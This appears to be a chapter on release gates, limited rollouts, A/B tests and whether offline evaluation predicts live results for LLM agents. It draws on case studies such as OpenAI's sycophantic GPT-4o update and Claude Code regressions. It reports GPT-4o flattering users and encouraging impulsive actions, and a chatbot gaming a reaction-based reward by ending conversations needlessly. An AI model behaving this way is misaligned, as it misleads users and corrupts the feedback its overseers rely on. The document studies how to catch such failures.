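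Automated checks easily catch severe regressions. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately removed key safety rules from prompts for sorting support tickets. Policy compliance fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on the other, and the automated check blocked both. It also blocked a subtler change that lowered compliance by 8 and 2 points. Each test used 60 tickets, so a 2-point drop is about one ticket, and a limit strict enough to block that may also block versions that are no worse.

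### Designing a release gate

A *release gate* is a rule that blocks a version unless its results meet stated conditions. The obvious condition for a regression suite, that every task must pass, can block even a reliable version. Suppose the shop has 50 regression tasks, and version A passes each of them 98% of the time. The chance that all 50 pass in one run is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the gate would block version A itself 64% of the time. Developers would soon learn to rerun the suite until every task passed.

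Repeated trials can help or make matters worse, depending on how the rule combines them. The table compares five rules, assuming that trials are independent and that all other tasks keep their 98% success rate:

| Rule | Blocks an unchanged version | Blocks if one task always fails | Blocks if one task falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial per task, all must pass | 64% | 100% | 81% |
| Three trials per task, all must pass | 95% | 100% | 99% |
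| Three trials per task, at least two must pass | 6% | 100% | 53% |
| One trial per task, with one retry after a failure | 2% | 100% | 26% |
| One trial per task, up to three failures allowed | 2% | 7% | 5% |

Allowing three failures almost never blocks a good version, but it usually misses a task that has stopped working altogether. A limit on total failures is suited to detecting a gradual loss spread over many tasks, while the two-out-of-three rule is better at finding a single broken task. Retrying failed tasks takes little compute, but it hides tasks that have become unreliable because a task passes if either attempt succeeds (pass@2).

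*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends three to five trials and a threshold on pass^k, for example 95%, for ordinary rules. Version A has a 94% chance of passing a task three times in a row, so even a 95% threshold on pass^3 over the 50 tasks would block it 57% of the time. The paper notes that such a threshold gives only a rough indication on a small set of tasks. Before using a new gate on anything else, a team can run the current version through it 20 times to see how often the gate blocks that version.

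For the suite as a whole, the release gate needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop in score that is still acceptable. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, simulated how often such gates err. With 200 tasks, a simple rule that releases a version unless it scores more than 3 points below the old one released 29% of versions that were truly 5 points worse and held back 18% of versions that hadn't changed. Their own gate estimates the probability that the new version is more than 3 points worse and sends it to human review if that probability reaches 40%. It released 22% of the worse versions and held back 24% of the unchanged ones.

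The improvement comes mostly from being stricter. A simple rule with a 2-point margin would have error rates of roughly 23% and 25%, almost the same as theirs. Neither rule can do much better with 200 tasks and independent runs, though pairing results by task would help.

In Zeloni and colleagues' design, the release gate sends a case to a person if the judge returns unusable output, instead of recording a pass or a zero. It also blocks any version that leaks personal data, whatever its average score. *AgentAssay* likewise requires manual review when results are inconclusive or test coverage is below a set minimum.

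Separate limits matter because a serious fault may not lower the main score. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a marketing assistant through 38 test runs before its launch. The gate had limits for task success, preserved context, response time, safety and cited evidence. The first two builds scored 100% on task success, but only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any, so the gate rejected both. It passed the other 36. Maiorano reports that a gate without the evidence limit would have missed both severe failures, but this is true almost by definition, since they counted as severe because of their low evidence coverage.

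Maiorano's safety limit of 95% would allow one refund to a stranger across the shop's 30 identity tasks. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* keeps its safety thresholds absolute, and the shop should do the same for unauthorized refunds. Running each identity task ten times, for 300 trials in all, would give about a 95% chance of catching a version that refunds strangers in 1% of trials. An absolute limit will also sometimes block versions with very low failure rates. If version A refunds a stranger once in 1,000 trials, the rule will block it in 26% of runs. These blocks are easier to accept than a false alarm on a missing date, because the transcript will show either a real unauthorized refund or a grader fault, and the team needs to fix both.

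The complete gate might look like this:

```
release gate for the refund agent, revision 4

block if:
  - any of 300 identity trials ends in a refund to a stranger
  - any regression task fails two of its three trials
  - the 95% interval for new minus old lies wholly below -3 points

hold for a person if:
  - that interval includes -3 points
  - more than 2% of trials have no valid result
  - a transcript reviewer objects

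otherwise: start the limited rollout
```

The team has to write these conditions before it sees the results. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds that nobody may drop a failing case just to let a version pass, though experts can revise or retire a case when the policy changes.

### Limited rollout and rollback

Live use differs from the test suite in ways that are hard to simulate. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) found that the same model can answer the same prompt differently when it is sent on its own than when it is sent through a logged-in account with stored memories. Real customers also send photographs, return to a conversation after a break and ask about two orders at once.

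A limited rollout, also called a canary release, sends a small share of these customers to the new version. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 refund requests a day and sends 5% of them to version C. After three days, C has handled 300 requests. A fault that affects 1% of requests has a 95% chance of having occurred at least once by then, while one that affects 0.1% has a 26% chance. A fault can also occur without being noticed. Customers rarely complain about refunds they didn't deserve, so somebody has to compare the refunds with the policy.

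*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires every limited rollout to have a stop condition and a person with the authority to stop it. For the shop, the condition might be one refund without an identity check, or transfers to human staff in more than 15% of conversations. The paper also treats any version changed during the rollout as a new candidate. If the team rewords C's prompt on the second day, the first day's results no longer count toward the release.

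Rollback restores the old configuration but doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as paying a refund to a stranger. The shop can reduce this risk by requiring human approval for refunds above $100 during the rollout and recording every order that version C touches. It also has to keep version A ready to run, including the model release it uses.

After full release, the team watches for complaints and for changes in the agent's behavior. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests monitoring unusual refusals and shifts in which tools an agent calls, and using such shifts to trigger new tests. A sudden fall in policy lookups could reveal a problem before customers report wrong answers. The logs contain customers' private data, so the paper also calls for redaction and access controls. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that some of the suite's graders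 can also run on live conversations, which lets a team compare live results with its offline baseline.

### What an A/B test adds

An A/B test randomly assigns customers to the old or the new version and compares the results. Because assignment is random, outside events such as a holiday rush affect both groups and are unlikely to skew the comparison. The shop could measure how many customers get their problem solved without contacting it again within seven days.

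Detecting a small improvement takes many customers. If version A solves 80% of problems, the shop needs about 6,300 customers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and about 25,000 for a 1-point gain. At 2,000 requests a day split evenly, the tests would take about 6 and 25 days, respectively. Anthropic also points out that an A/B test covers only changes that a team deploys, and doesn't show why a measure moved unless someone can review the transcripts.

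A poorly chosen measure can mislead as badly as a weak grader. The bank Nubank tracks satisfaction with its AI support agents and the share of requests they resolve without human staff. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that a team can raise satisfaction with the agent by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to people. The shop should therefore choose one main measure and set limits on others, such as transfers and total refunds.

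### Do offline scores predict live results?

If offline gains reliably led to live gains, the shop could skip many A/B tests. Nubank's experience is encouraging. Gupta and colleagues compared successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Each version started with 1% of traffic, and those with fewer offline failures generally earned higher satisfaction scores. Compared with the first version, the best two cut the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by about 37 points. Another version that barely improved offline also had almost no gain in satisfaction.

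The versions differed greatly. The first couldn't look up a delivery, while later ones could reissue a card, so the result doesn't show that a 3-point offline gain predicts anything. Nubank also used its offline scores to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows how those would have done with customers. The relationship between offline scores and satisfaction differed between products, too. For a debt agent, a 3.5-point fall in offline failures accompanied a 40-point rise in satisfaction. For a credit-limit agent, failures on two offline measures fell by 11 and 15 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5 points.

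In a second success, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would get a heart-shaped "Love" reaction (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests.

They then trained the chatbot to earn a higher score. In an A/B test, the most aggressively trained version got 28% more Love reactions than the baseline. But its offline helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it began to end conversations unnecessarily. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because users often leave a heart on a farewell. The offline score used in training still predicted the live reactions, but neither measured whether the chatbot had become more useful. Han and colleagues recommend using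 that training score only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

An LLM judge's scores can also agree only partly with how people respond. In *SkillChain* (2026), a shopping assistant that improved according to an LLM judge also did better in a one-week A/B test, where the share of users who interacted with it was 1.92 percentage points higher. However, *SkillChain* reports that the judge's scores barely rose on one kind of open-ended request, even though people strongly preferred the new version.

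Claims that a judge can predict A/B test winners need a baseline. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) explains that the changed page wins most of the tests in published collections of web-page tests. A judge that always picks the changed page is therefore right about 75% to 85% of the time in these collections, but it can't help a team decide whether to release a change.

According to *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a team needs a history of similar changes, with the offline gain and live effect of each, before it can release on offline scores alone. A judge that agrees with human reviewers isn't enough on its own. The team uses the history to learn how well offline gains predict live effects. It then estimates the probability of a live loss from a new change's measured offline gain, and releases the change only if that probability is low, say at most 10%.

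Schultzberg's example is a support agent with invented but plausible numbers. The best estimate of the live effect, in percentage points, is:

m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The true effect varies around this estimate with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. Assuming a normal distribution, a change with a measured offline gain of 1 point has a 33% chance of making things worse for customers, and one with a gain of 4 points has about a 4% chance. The rule is to release changes that score above +2.94 points offline, drop those below −3.02 and run an A/B test on the rest, which would be about 80% of changes.

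That example assumes a suite with a standard error of 1 point. The shop's suite has a standard error of 2.8 points, which would raise the threshold for release to about 8 points. Version C leads A by 7.5 points, so it would need an A/B test even if the team hadn't tuned it on the same tasks.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. An LLM judge's ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in live effects. The calculated release threshold was a gain of 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so every headline would have gone to an A/B test. However, the judge rated how clearly each headline described its article, while the live test counted clicks. The result shows the risk of measuring the wrong quality, but it doesn't show that well-matched offline tests fail.

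When a team releases changes without A/B testing them, it stops learning whether its offline scores still predict live results. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random share of the changes that would otherwise skip the test.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had gone through offline tests, safety tests, hands-on testing by experts and a small A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

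Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none had explicitly flagged *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. OpenAI had discussed that risk before and was researching related problems, but its release process included no test for it. OpenAI had to weigh favorable test results against a vague objection, and it released the update because users had responded well.

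The rollout finished on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The offline tests and the A/B test had related weaknesses. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used those ratings. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a more sycophantic model will do well on such a test. Anthropic compares layers of testing to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer catches what another misses, but this only works if the layers miss different problems.

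OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its offline tests and A/B experiments
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- offer some updates first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase
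- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the decision easy to understand. OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of measured signals, most of them good, and researchers are used to trusting measurements over a gut feeling. Lambert adds that models often feel odd and that it is hard to pin down why. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is unclear how reliable a warning their unease was.

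### Three failures in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

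In the first case, the tests worked, but Anthropic misjudged what users wanted. On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. A release gate can enforce a trade-off, but a team can't work out from test results how much quality a shorter wait is worth.

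The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it took each step. On March 26, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. The bug repeated the deletion on every later turn instead of doing it once, so the agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

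The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. The shop's suite would miss a similar bug because none of its simulated customers leaves for an hour and comes back.

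The third failure came from one instruction added to the prompt. Anthropic wanted its new model, Opus 4.7, to write less, so it told the agent to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss on the chosen evaluations, and Anthropic released the change on April 16. During the investigation, it removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. If that means 3 percentage points, the shop's 200-task suite would usually fail to detect it too.

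Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing individual lines. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely. It also plans to have more staff use the exact public version and to improve its automated code review. When Anthropic gave both models the change that caused the caching bug, along with all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

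InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the failures to a narrow test suite and to staff using different builds from the public. That explanation fits the bug and the prompt line better than the change in reasoning effort, because Anthropic had measured that change's downside. InfoQ also reports that some users doubted Anthropic's stated motive for deleting old reasoning and suspected that it did so to save money.

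In an outside audit reported by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 234,760 tool calls from Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had shifted from studying code first toward editing it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. But better monitoring might have caught such a shift, because a company can track the order of tool calls automatically, without waiting for customers to agree on what feels wrong.

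### What teams do in practice

Formal release gates were less common in 2025 than the advice might suggest. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents. Fifteen had no curated set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules in code (respondents could choose more than one). With so few answers, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The interviewed teams that used LLM judges all combined them with human review. Some sent uncertain cases to experts and checked a random sample of the confident ones.

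Lack of discipline is only one possible explanation. Some teams spent months collecting and labeling data for regulated fields, and others customized their agent so heavily for each client that a shared test suite made little sense. An AI agent for insurance may get no clear signal of success until a claim is paid or refused. The survey reached people mainly through the researchers' networks and events, and it closed in October 2025, so the percentages may not describe current practice.

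### Automated gates and human vetoes

The argument for an automated gate is strongest when changes are frequent. A team that edits its prompt five times a day can't have experts read 200 transcripts each time. A written rule also applies equally to every change, regardless of who made or favors it, and leaves a record of why a version was released. Human reviewers can also miss problems, as they did with Claude Code's caching bug.

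A human veto lets a reviewer stop a release, at least for a while, over problems the rule leaves out. In the GPT-4o case, often described as a failure to listen to people, testers could only raise concerns, and the people who made the final decision could overrule them.

Rejecting every version that draws a vague objection from a reviewer can waste a lot of good work if reviewers often object to good versions. Suppose 5 of every 100 versions are harmful, and reviewers object to 4 of those and to 19 of the 95 good ones. Only 4 of their 23 objections are then right. Canceling all 23 versions would discard the 19 good ones, while holding each for two days would do little harm compared with releasing the 4 harmful ones. A vague objection is therefore a better reason to investigate a version than to reject it outright.

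Suppose one of the shop's managers says that version C sounds unfriendly but can't point to a broken rule. The team holds the release and shows other managers 40 pairs of replies, one from A and one from C, without saying which is which. If the managers prefer A's tone in 28 pairs, the result is unlikely to be luck, so the team revises C and adds a question about tone to the judge's rubric. If the managers are evenly split, the team releases C to 5% of customers the next morning.
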